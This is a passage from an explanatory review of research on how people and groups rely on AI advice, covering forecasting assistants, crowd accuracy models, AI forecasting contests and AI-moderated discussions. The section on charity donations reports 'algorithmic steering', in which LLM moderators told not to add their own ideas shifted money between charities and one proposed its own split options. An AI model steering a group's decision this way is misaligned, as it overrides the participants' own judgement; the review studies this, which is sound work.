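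Participants' reported trust in AI rose over the session, even in the groups, which seemed to rely on it less than individuals did.

### Why the two experiments might disagree

The procedures differed in several ways that could affect how much a group relies on AI.

| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting reoffending | Logic puzzles |
| Before seeing the advice | No answer required | Everyone answered alone |
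| Discussion | Anonymous online chat | Face to face |
| Group size | Two or three | Four |
| Advice | A prediction without reasons | An answer with an explanation |
| Groups' reliance on AI, compared with individuals' | Higher | Apparently lower |

The most important difference is probably that Natali's participants answered alone first. A randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, supports this explanation. Early advice can affect which details of a case people notice, so they may never form the view that would have contradicted it.

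However, the individuals in Natali's study also answered first, so answering first can't by itself explain why the groups seemed to resist errors better. It may help groups more because members can compare several independent answers. If four people each have a 50% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of one another, at least one will solve it 94% of the time. Someone will then usually have a reason to object when the chatbot is wrong. In Chiang's groups, everyone saw the same prediction before forming an opinion, so fewer members may have had an objection to raise.

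A group member who disagrees with the algorithm must also convince the others. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the steps, and the rest of the group can check them even if a chatbot gives a different answer. But nobody in a chatroom can prove that a particular defendant will not reoffend. Because the group can't settle the question by argument, it has more use for the algorithm's advice as a tiebreaker.

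### A second opinion beside the AI's

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested the effect of another person's independent opinion without discussion. In their first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15. Some also saw the judgement of another worker, who had read the review without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers chose workers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the version of the experiment.

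In all three versions, the second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. Both effects tended to be larger when the workers disagreed with the AI more often. With the workers who agreed with it most often, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6 points.

Because this AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the second opinion would cause more errors than it prevented. In 100 reviews, it would prevent about 3 errors among the 25 on which the AI was wrong and cause about 4.6 among the 75 on which it was right. At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time. Lu and colleagues, however, found no significant change in accuracy.

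Seeing a worker disagree with the AI made people less likely to follow it, whether or not the AI was right. People who saw a worker agree with the AI were no more likely to follow it than people who saw no second opinion. Lu and colleagues suggest that people took disagreement as a sign that the AI was generally unreliable, without working out which opinion was correct.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The content was the same, and the change of label had no significant effect on reliance. The disagreement itself therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the second opinion came from a human. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested panels of up to five AIs on tasks that included predicting reoffending, found a similar pattern. People relied on the panel more when the AIs all agreed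 and less when they disagreed, but disagreement did not reliably make decisions more accurate.

A third experiment let some of its 336 participants decide when to ask for a second opinion. Only a little over a third of those who had this option used it. Lu and colleagues matched 31 people who had asked for opinions from the workers who agreed most with the AI to similar people who had no such option. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. This is promising but fairly weak evidence, since people who ask for help may differ from others in ways that matching doesn't capture. Across everyone who had the option, under-reliance rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

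### When groups dilute advice and when they amplify it

A group is most likely to discount an AI's advice if it has already reached its own answer. *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2019) showed this with advice from people. Students, working alone or in pairs, estimated quantities such as the percentage of households with pets, then saw someone else's estimate and could revise theirs. On the percentage questions, individuals gave the advice a weight of 0.34, while pairs gave it 0.22.

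Pairs have some reason to give advice less weight than individuals do. If three people make equally good, independent estimates, each deserves a third of the weight, so a pair should give an outsider's estimate a weight of 0.33 and an individual should give it 0.50. Both gave it about two-thirds of those weights. But pairs also discounted advice on questions where almost everyone erred in the same direction, so that a second person could do little to improve the estimate. An earlier experiment, *The Cost of Collaboration*, traced the discounting to confidence, since people who had worked in pairs were more certain of their estimates. If groups treat AI advice the same way, those that have already agreed on an answer will resist bad advice but also reject some good advice. Natali's group-first groups appeared to reject more correct advice than the AI-first groups.

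Amplification is more likely when the advice arrives before members have formed opinions, when they are unsure, and when they must agree on an answer that none of them can prove. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions. Teams that received advice early adopted it more readily and made less effort to work out together how the predictors related to the outcome. Early advice improved their decisions overall but harmed their performance when the algorithm was poor. Chiang's groups met all three conditions for amplification. A later experiment gave groups an AI devil's advocate to raise objections that members had not.

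Advice from one AI can also make a group look more certain than it should. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Enhancement Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Group Decision-Making*, had groups of ten estimate quantities, such as a person's age from a photograph. Members did not talk, but they saw the group's average and, in some rounds, an AI's prediction, which brought their estimates closer together. This follows from arithmetic. If every member gives the AI's prediction the same weight, *w*, the gap between any two members' estimates shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its former size. For example, two forecasters who start at 40% and 80% and each move halfway towards an AI's forecast of 90% end at 65% and 85%. The gap between them would halve in this way even if the AI's forecast were badly wrong.

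## Forecasters with AI assistants

Forecasting is a good test of trust in AI because nobody knows the right answer when people make their forecasts, but the forecasts can be checked later. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave some forecasters a careful AI assistant and others a deliberately biased one. They recruited 1,152 people online on 21 November 2023 and kept the 991 who passed an attention check and used the assistant they were given.

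Participants forecast six numbers for December 2023:

- the closing value of an index of American transport shares
- the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean
- Bitcoin's hash rate, which measures the computing power behind the currency
- the number of commercial flights operating worldwide on 31 December
- the number of AI papers appearing on a large preprint server
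- the price of a dollar in roubles

They could enter any number they liked. Three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won $100 each.

The careful assistant was GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It was to start from the base rate (how similar cases usually turn out), adjust for current circumstances and give a range of uncertainty. The biased assistant was the same LLM with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. A control group had an older, weaker LLM with instructions not to forecast. Participants had to send their assistant at least one message, and beyond that could use it as much as they wanted.

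Schoenegger and colleagues scored each forecast by its distance from the true value, so lower scores are better. They trimmed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end, because a few people had entered wildly wrong numbers. To make the questions comparable, they then divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. They also asked both GPT-4-Turbo assistants the six questions with no participant involved.

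| Question | Careful assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | Error, control group | Error with careful assistant | Error with biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport shares | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
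| AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Compared with the control group, the careful assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%. Both reductions were statistically significant, but the difference between the two assistants was not. More skilled forecasters improved about as much as less skilled ones.

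### How much depends on one question

Although 991 people took part, they answered only six questions, and a different six could have given a different result. One check is to leave out each question in turn and average the other five. Both assistants beat the control every time, so that finding doesn't depend on any single question. The ranking of the two assistants is less stable, since they tie at 0.69 without the transport shares question and the careful one moves ahead without the Bitcoin question.

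Many participants seem to have confused Bitcoin's hash rate with its price in dollars, a far smaller number. People with the biased assistant made this mistake less often, and their median forecast was about 100,000 times that of the other groups. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question only after they saw the data, so this is weaker evidence than their main result.

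### Why biased advice could help

Few people know how many commercial flights operate on a given day, and their guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Advice that is 46% too high would then be a great improvement. Guo and colleagues compare people with the best they could have done using the available information, and by that standard following such advice needn't be an error.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that discussing numbers and uncertainty with an LLM made people think harder. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the control assistant was both weaker and told not to forecast. There was also no group without AI, so if the control assistant confused or distracted people, the gains from the other two assistants would look larger than they were. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely, though, that LLM help does harm overall.

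The result doesn't show that people noticed the biased assistant's flaws and corrected for them. On the migrants question, where the assistant's forecast was nearly six times the true number, its users did barely better than the control group, and on the rouble question they did worse. But they did fairly well on AI papers, where its forecast was more than four times too high, and they beat the careful assistant's users on flights. The forecasts they received in their own chats may have differed from these, since an LLM's answers vary with chance and with the wording of the question.

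Participants didn't record a forecast before chatting, so the experiment can't measure weight of advice. It also doesn't test AI authority bias, because it had no human adviser for comparison.

### Individual gains and the crowd's forecast

An average or median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the assistants to weaken this effect by making forecasts more alike. They tested this indirectly by comparing the accuracy of the groups' median forecasts.

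| Average error | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, neither assistant made the crowd's forecasts less accurate, and the biased one improved them. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the biased assistant still helped individuals but nearly doubled the error of the median forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that AI assistance does not consistently make crowd forecasts worse, but they are undecided about its overall effect.

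The direction of the biased assistant's errors could explain this reversal. All six of its forecasts were too high. People guessing by themselves may err in both directions, but if they all move towards a number that is too high, their errors no longer cancel. On the Bitcoin question, many people in the other groups guessed far too low, so a push upwards helped.

The medians are only an indirect measure of how similar the forecasts were. The paper's description of the calculation is also slightly ambiguous. It could mean the median of people's individual errors, which would be weak evidence about a crowd. On every question, the size of people's errors varied less with either assistant than in the control group. This may mean that their forecasts were more similar, although two people can make equally large errors in opposite directions.

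### Why advice that helps each person can hurt the average

A simple model shows how this can happen even when the AI has no bias. Ten people each estimate a percentage. Their errors are independent, average zero in the long run and have a standard deviation of 20 points. All ten then see the same AI forecast, whose error is also unbiased, is independent of theirs and has a standard deviation of 12 points. Each person moves their estimate towards the forecast by the same weight of advice, *w*.

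One person's final error is (1 − *w*) times their own error plus *w* times the AI's error. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds up for independent errors. If *s* is the standard deviation of a person's own error and *t* is that of the AI's, then:

individual error² = (1 − *w*)² × *s*² + *w*² × *t*²

Averaging *n* people's forecasts divides the variance of their own errors by *n*. It doesn't reduce the AI's error, because every forecast contains the same one:

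average's error² = (1 − *w*)² × *s*² / *n* + *w*² × *t*²

With *s* = 20, *t* = 12 and *n* = 10, the formulas give these errors in percentage points:

| Weight each person gives the AI | Individual's error | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.22 | 15.9 | 5.6 |
| 0.50 | 11.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.74 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the best weight. For an individual it is *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²), or 400/544, which is 0.74. For the average it is (*s*²/*n*) / (*s*²/*n* + *t*²), or 40/184, which is 0.22. The weights differ because the AI is much more accurate than any one person here but much less accurate than the average of all ten.

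In this example, the average becomes worse than it would be without AI once the weight exceeds 0.43, which is twice its best value. People in Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment gave advice labeled as coming from an algorithm a weight of 0.45. If everyone uses the weight of 0.74, groups of up to four still do better than they would without the AI, but larger groups do worse.

No individual in the model over-trusts the AI, because giving it a weight of 0.74 makes each person's own forecast as accurate as possible. The group loses accuracy because it counts the AI's error ten times, which can happen without automation bias or AI authority bias.

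The group can avoid this by averaging the ten unaided forecasts and then adding the AI's forecast once, with a weight of 0.22. That reduces the error from 6.3 to 5.6. The AI's forecast then counts as much as 2.8 people's forecasts, because 400/144 is 2.8.

### When people's own errors overlap

The model's most doubtful assumption is that people make independent errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament with 6,608 participants and 497 questions. Three forecasters were all wrong on the same question 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

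If people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the unaided average is *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) instead of *s*²/*n*. With a correlation of 0.2, ten people's average has an error of 10.6 points instead of 6.3. Following the AI halfway reduces this to 8.0, and even the weight of 0.74 reduces it to 9.3. So the AI does the most harm to a group whose members would have made different mistakes, and less to one such as a committee whose members all read the same briefing.

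The tournament data also suggest that seeing each other's forecasts aligns people's errors more than having the same training does. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. But team members may have resembled each other from the start, so seeing the forecasts may not have been the cause.

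An AI that teaches people a skill could therefore harm a crowd's accuracy less than one that gives everyone a number. An experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), fits this idea. One group diagnosed 15 cases with an AI's help and then 15 without it. On the unaided cases, its members were right 87.7% of the time, against 77.8% in a group that never had AI. Committees formed within each group scored 93.2% and 82.1% respectively. If members' errors had been independent, the committees would have scored 95.8% and 87.4%, so shared errors lowered the AI-assisted group's score by 2.6 points and the other group's by 5.3. But shared errors lowered the score of a third group, which had the AI's help in a training phase, by 5.8 points, so the benefit seems to depend on how people practise with the AI.

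### Whether different AIs make different errors

Forecasters who consult different AIs may still make similar errors, because the AIs' own errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlation between errors averaged 0.77 across pairs of models, and all three tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

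If the ten people in the model split themselves among three AIs with this correlation, and followed them halfway, their average would have an error of 6.4 points. That is better than the 6.8 they get from one shared AI, but no better than using no AI. With three independent AIs, the error would be 4.7 points.

Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When an event that everyone thought unlikely happens, every forecaster has a large error in the same direction, so surprising outcomes alone raise the correlation. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any misconception. Spiro did not calculate the figure for individual people on the same questions. The three models are also old now.

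A different experiment suggests that some variety remains. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three LLMs forecast 202 questions, read one another's reasoning and revise their forecasts. Revising improved the median forecast by about 4% when three different models had the same background information, but it didn't help three copies of one model. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which the LLM predicts whether people's forecasts will be too high or too low and adjusts its own in the opposite direction.

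### Hybrid forecasting before chatbots

Researchers had to decide how much weight to give machine forecasts well before people could chat with a machine. In 2019, an American intelligence research agency ran a competition for systems that combined human and machine forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these systems, SAGE. Over eight months, it covered 398 questions on subjects such as elections, disease and exchange rates. Its machine forecasts came from statistical models that extended past trends, so they were available only for questions with suitable data.

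SAGE randomly assigned 547 people to see historical data, the same data with a model's forecast, or a version that let them adjust the model. Another 538 people used a separate website without charts or machine forecasts. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. SAGE's best combined forecast scored 0.307, about 10% better than the best purely human forecast, which scored 0.340.

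Machine forecasts explain only part of SAGE's advantage. SAGE's best method drew on forecasters from both websites, so it had more people's forecasts to average, and it combined them more cleverly. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that these two changes account for about 97% of the advantage, and that adding machine forecasts at the final stage accounts for the rest. However, many of SAGE's users could see the models' forecasts, so some of the human forecasts already reflected them. Among SAGE's own users, those who saw model forecasts produced a combined forecast about 6% better than those who did not, but this difference was not statistically significant.

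Seeing a model's forecast helped skilled individuals but not average ones, perhaps because it takes skill to know when a model is wrong. Schoenegger's later experiment with an LLM found no such difference, but it measured skill with only a few short questions.

SAGE's best method gave a machine forecast the weight of eight average forecasters where good data were available, and four elsewhere. This resembles the solution in the model above, where the AI counts as 2.8 people. With this weighting, the machine forecast had the most influence on questions that few people had answered. When the researchers deleted some human forecasts to imitate a shortage of people, the machine forecasts prevented much of the loss of accuracy in the combined forecast.

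### Forecasts before and after seeing an AI's

An organisation can avoid counting an AI's advice more than once only if it knows what its people thought before they saw it. The City Manager Game, an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, records these initial views. Participants play city managers who make a forecast from a card of information, see advice and then submit a final forecast. The advice is labelled as coming from an organisation's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. In one part of the game, it appears automatically. In another, participants must enter a code within a time limit to get the personal AI's advice, which separates their willingness to ask for advice from their willingness to follow it.

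The earlier experiments on teams found that people rely more on an algorithm's advice when they see it early. In forecasting, another reason to show the advice late is that the organisation keeps a set of unaided forecasts it can average separately.

Outside the laboratory, Spiro looked for signs that chatbots had influenced the combined forecasts on Metaculus. The study compared forecasts on 179 questions just before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts had moved slightly towards what LLMs later predicted, but their move towards the truth accounted for this shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also covered a period when few forecasters could have made a habit of consulting ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about forecasters today. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock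 Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, top human forecasters now use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

AI can also pass arguments between people instead of giving a forecast. In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026), groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans discussed upcoming games on a platform where AI agents connected their conversations. They predicted 62% of 50 results correctly, compared with the 50% expected from betting odds, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The comparison with betting odds also doesn't show whether the fans would have done as well without the AI.

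### How accurate AI forecasters are now

When Schoenegger's participants made their forecasts in 2023, LLMs forecasting alone were clearly worse than a good human crowd. Since then the gap has almost closed. Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) and a team of the ten best bots, AI systems that research questions and submit forecasts automatically. On the contest's scale, zero means the teams were equally accurate and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

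The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

Other comparisons have had similar results. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute had to adjust for newer questions.

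These results describe the best systems, and most AI forecasters are considerably worse. When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer contest, their score fell to −12.08. Individual Pros also did better than the team scores suggest, since four of the ten beat every bot. In the spring contest, Metaculus entered dozens of simple bots that gave various LLMs the same instructions. None finished in the top ten, and only one in the top 20. An ordinary chatbot's forecasts are probably closer to those of the simple bots than to the winners'.

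### What counts as over-trust when AI matches professionals

Suppose the AI in the model improves until its error is 6.3 points, the same as that of the average forecast of ten unaided people. The best weight for an amateur with an error of 20 points to give the AI then rises from 0.74 to 0.91, so moving only halfway towards it gives it too little weight. A professional who is as accurate as the AI, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, should still move only halfway.

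With the better AI, over-trust no longer makes the group less accurate than it would be with no AI. If all ten people give the AI a weight of 0.91, their average has an error of 5.8 points, compared with 6.3 without it. But giving the AI half the weight would reduce the error to 4.5, so a group that almost copies the AI misses most of the possible improvement.

That improvement depends on people and the AI making different mistakes. If the errors in the people's average and the AI's forecast had a correlation of 0.5, the best combination of the two would have an error of 5.5 points instead of 4.5. As more forecasters use AI for research, their errors may become more like the AI's, and there would be less reason to ask them for a separate opinion.

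Organisations also struggle to tell from experience whether they trust an AI too much. An AI that gave an event a 70% chance was not necessarily wrong if the event didn't happen, so over-reliance can't be measured in the usual way, by counting how often people follow wrong advice. Only a long record shows whether the AI forecasts well. Metaculus compared bots and Pros on 99 questions in spring 2026, and the true difference could have been about 3.6 points larger or smaller than the one it measured. With ten questions of similar variability, the margin would be about 13 points, so a committee that makes ten forecasts a year could not tell from one year's results whether a bot matches professionals or is clearly worse.

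A good record on one type of question may not carry over to another. Most contest questions are about whether something will happen, but a committee usually wants to know what will happen if it chooses a particular policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a new test to measure the gap.

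## Discussions run by an AI: dividing donations and drafting common statements

An AI moderator can steer a group by choosing which proposals to repeat, whom to question and when to ask for agreement. To study AI-run discussions, researchers at Google DeepMind put LLMs in charge of live chats about charitable donations and built an AI that drafts common statements for people who disagree about politics.

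### Dividing $7,200 in five-minute chats

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide real money, $7,200 in total, among nine charities. The two studies had 879 places, filled by 846 people because a few took part twice. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three new charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. The researchers donated the money according to these final divisions and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed more closely, which gave participants a reason to seek agreement.

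The first study, with 204 participants, compared three LLMs as moderators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. In the second study, with 675 participants, each group had one round without a moderator and two rounds with Gemini, which used a different strategy in each. One strategy was to summarise members' views. The other, which the researchers call principles-based, was to watch for six common problems, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons, and respond with a question or prompt. Under both strategies, Gemini had instructions not to introduce its own ideas.

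The main outcome was the change in a consensus score, which ranges from 0 to 100. The score compares how much members' amounts for each charity differ with how much they would differ if all the amounts were shuffled at random. Identical divisions score 100, and agreement no better than chance scores 25. Two invented groups illustrate a quirk in the score.

| Three members' divisions (%) | Consensus score |
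|---|---|
| 60/20/20, 50/30/20, 50/20/30 | 90 |
| 34/33/33, 33/34/33, 33/33/34 | 0 |

Members of the second group almost agree, but the score is 0 because the charities' shares hardly differ, so even one-point disagreements look large by comparison. Parisi and colleagues also report simpler measures of how far apart members' divisions were, which don't have this problem. Those showed no clear benefit from an AI moderator either.

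| Second study | No moderator | Summarising AI | Principles-based AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Increase | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from participants per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in members' number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

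Neither strategy increased consensus significantly more than an unmoderated discussion. There was little room for improvement, since the median score after an unmoderated discussion was already 100. The principles-based AI may also have worked against quick agreement on purpose. The problem it diagnosed most often, 636 times, was that members had agreed too early or without giving reasons.

### Evidence of steering

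The AI moderators seem to have changed where some of the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less after discussions with the principles-based AI than after unmoderated discussions, and 3.8 points less after discussions with the summarising AI. On a rough calculation that weights all rounds equally, the two shifts together cost the charity about $65, compared with the $712 it received from the second study.

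Parisi and colleagues call this "algorithmic steering", but they describe the analysis as exploratory because they had designed the study to measure consensus. Nine charities and two strategies give 18 comparisons, of which about one would be statistically significant by chance at the usual threshold. The shifts for the Global Fund for Women met a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001), so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, each charity came up only once per group, so each comparison is between two sets of about 75 groups. People who have just agreed on a split give nearly the same answer, so if the test treated the three members of a group as independent, the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

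The comparison also used only the final divisions. The groups with an AI moderator may have included more people who disliked the charity from the start, or who saw it alongside more popular charities. Subtracting each member's first division from the final one would largely correct for these differences.

The first study provides weaker evidence because every group in it had an AI moderator. Parisi and colleagues report that Gemini increased donations to the International Fund for Animal Welfare compared with unmoderated groups, but those unmoderated groups must have come from the second study, which recruited its participants separately.

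One transcript from the first study shows how steering could happen. A participant suggested 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for orphans. Another preferred to split everything between the animal charities, but added that they "can definitely change". Gemini repeated both proposals and stated that the second would leave the orphans with nothing. Nine seconds later, the first participant offered to accept the second proposal. Gemini then asked whether the group would be comfortable with 50/50/0 and invited anyone to argue for a "symbolic" share for the orphans. All three members agreed within about half a minute.

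The group might have reached the same answer without the AI, since all three members favoured animals. But the AI had turned a tentative suggestion into a formal proposal. GPT-5 mini went further in another discussion, where it opened by proposing three ways to split the donation and one participant simply answered "option b".

### A preference for moderation and a sense of inclusion

Parisi and colleagues report that participants in the second study significantly preferred discussions with an AI moderator. It's hard to tell how strong this preference was. Two of the three rounds had an AI moderator, so about two-thirds of people choosing a favourite at random would pick a moderated round. In the written comments, the researchers counted 239 cases in which someone preferred the unmoderated round because the group already agreed. If each came from a different person, they made up 35% of the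 participants, close to the one-third who would pick that round at random.

People who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer the unmoderated round (a correlation of -.32). In the first study, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude. Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words per discussion, while Claude wrote 226 and the three people in a group wrote about 100 to 120 combined.

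Many participants who preferred an AI moderator in the second study said it had made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because participants wrote slightly fewer messages with an AI moderator and their shares of the messages were no more equal. Message counts are a crude measure of inclusion, since a quiet member may feel included when a moderator repeats their only comment. But in the survey after each round, participants also reported feeling no more heard with an AI moderator than without one.

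Parisi and colleagues write that inclusion was the main reason for preferring an AI moderator, but it came second in their own counts for both strategies. For the summarising AI, people mentioned structure 141 times and inclusion 90 times. For the principles-based AI, they mentioned its questions 134 times and inclusion 106 times. The researchers also write that participants trusted the process more under the conditions that produced steering. Their survey included questions about satisfaction, feeling heard and working together effectively, but none about trust.

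An AI moderator can, however, make participation more equal in practice. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Each member saw only some of the facts, which favoured one city, while the full set favoured another. Groups had either no moderator, a single message encouraging them to share information, a human moderator, or GPT-4o as moderator.

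Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with the AI, 47% of those with a human moderator and 39% of those with no moderator. The AI named individual members in 68% of its messages, often to ask for their input, compared with 25% for the human moderators. Unlike members of the charity groups, these members had private information that a moderator could draw out.

The extra information did not lead to better decisions. Among groups with the AI, 23% chose the best city, compared with 30% of groups with a human moderator and 31% of groups with none, but these differences were not statistically significant. Participants rated the AI better than the human moderators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. The human moderators were ordinary participants, so a professional might have done better.

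### Authority or selection

The moderator's choice of which proposals to repeat could alone explain the shifts in the charity experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone gave a proposal more weight because an AI had repeated it. In a five-minute chat, a repeated proposal gets more attention than one that scrolls out of sight. People also tend to adjust from a number already mentioned, whoever mentioned it. Parisi and colleagues suggest that repetition may have turned unusual proposals into reference points or made them seem more legitimate. Only the legitimacy explanation involves authority, and that authority could come from the moderator role as much as from the AI.

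*Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) treats an AI's role in the discussion as itself a source of authority. An AI that takes notes in the background has little authority, while one that hosts the session controls who speaks and when. The paper also warns that people may be more likely to defer to an AI's framing if the AI speaks aloud.

An experiment could separate these influences. In each group, software would choose one member's proposal at random for the moderator to repeat. The same LLM would moderate every group, but half the groups would believe it was a person. Suppose repeating a proposal moved the final division 5 points towards it when participants thought the moderator was human, and 6 points when they knew it was an AI. AI authority bias would then account for one of the six points, and the other five would come from selection and from the standing of moderators in general.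 In a third set of groups, someone who appeared to be another participant would repeat the proposal, to show how much the moderator role matters.

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) used a similar design in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. In their second experiment, 2,611 people in Britain discussed whether healthcare should use AI, in groups of four or five, for ten minutes. In most groups, a bot called Alex interrupted three times with an argument nobody had mentioned. The bot worked the same way in all of these groups, but the researchers varied its label.

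| Bot's label | Distinct arguments from the group's members |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 |

Calling the moderator an AI made no significant difference to its influence. The title of moderator increased the bot's effect only when the label did not mention AI, and that increase may have come from the orange highlight on the moderator's messages rather than from the authority of the title. The experiment measured which arguments people voiced, not what they decided, so an AI label could still affect decisions like those in the charity task.

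### How the Habermas Machine writes a common statement

The Habermas Machine has a narrower role than a live moderator. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

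Each member writes a short opinion in private, and members never talk to each other. One LLM drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. Members see several winning drafts from repeated elections, rank them, and write criticisms of their favourite. The system then produces revised statements in the same way. People preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

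To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write the group's statement. These mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, without a round of criticism. They preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more when the researchers controlled for length.

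A separate panel of 155 people judged the AI's statements to be clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those written by human mediators. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements were fair summaries or included the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI is better than a skilled mediator.

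Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements in the standard procedure. The main article doesn't state whether they could tell the AI's statement from the mediator's when they compared the two, so the 56% can't serve as a measure of AI authority bias. Their preference was based on the text alone if they couldn't tell, but knowing which statement was the AI's may have made them judge it more or less favorably.

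### How opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average after people used the Habermas Machine. In one set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

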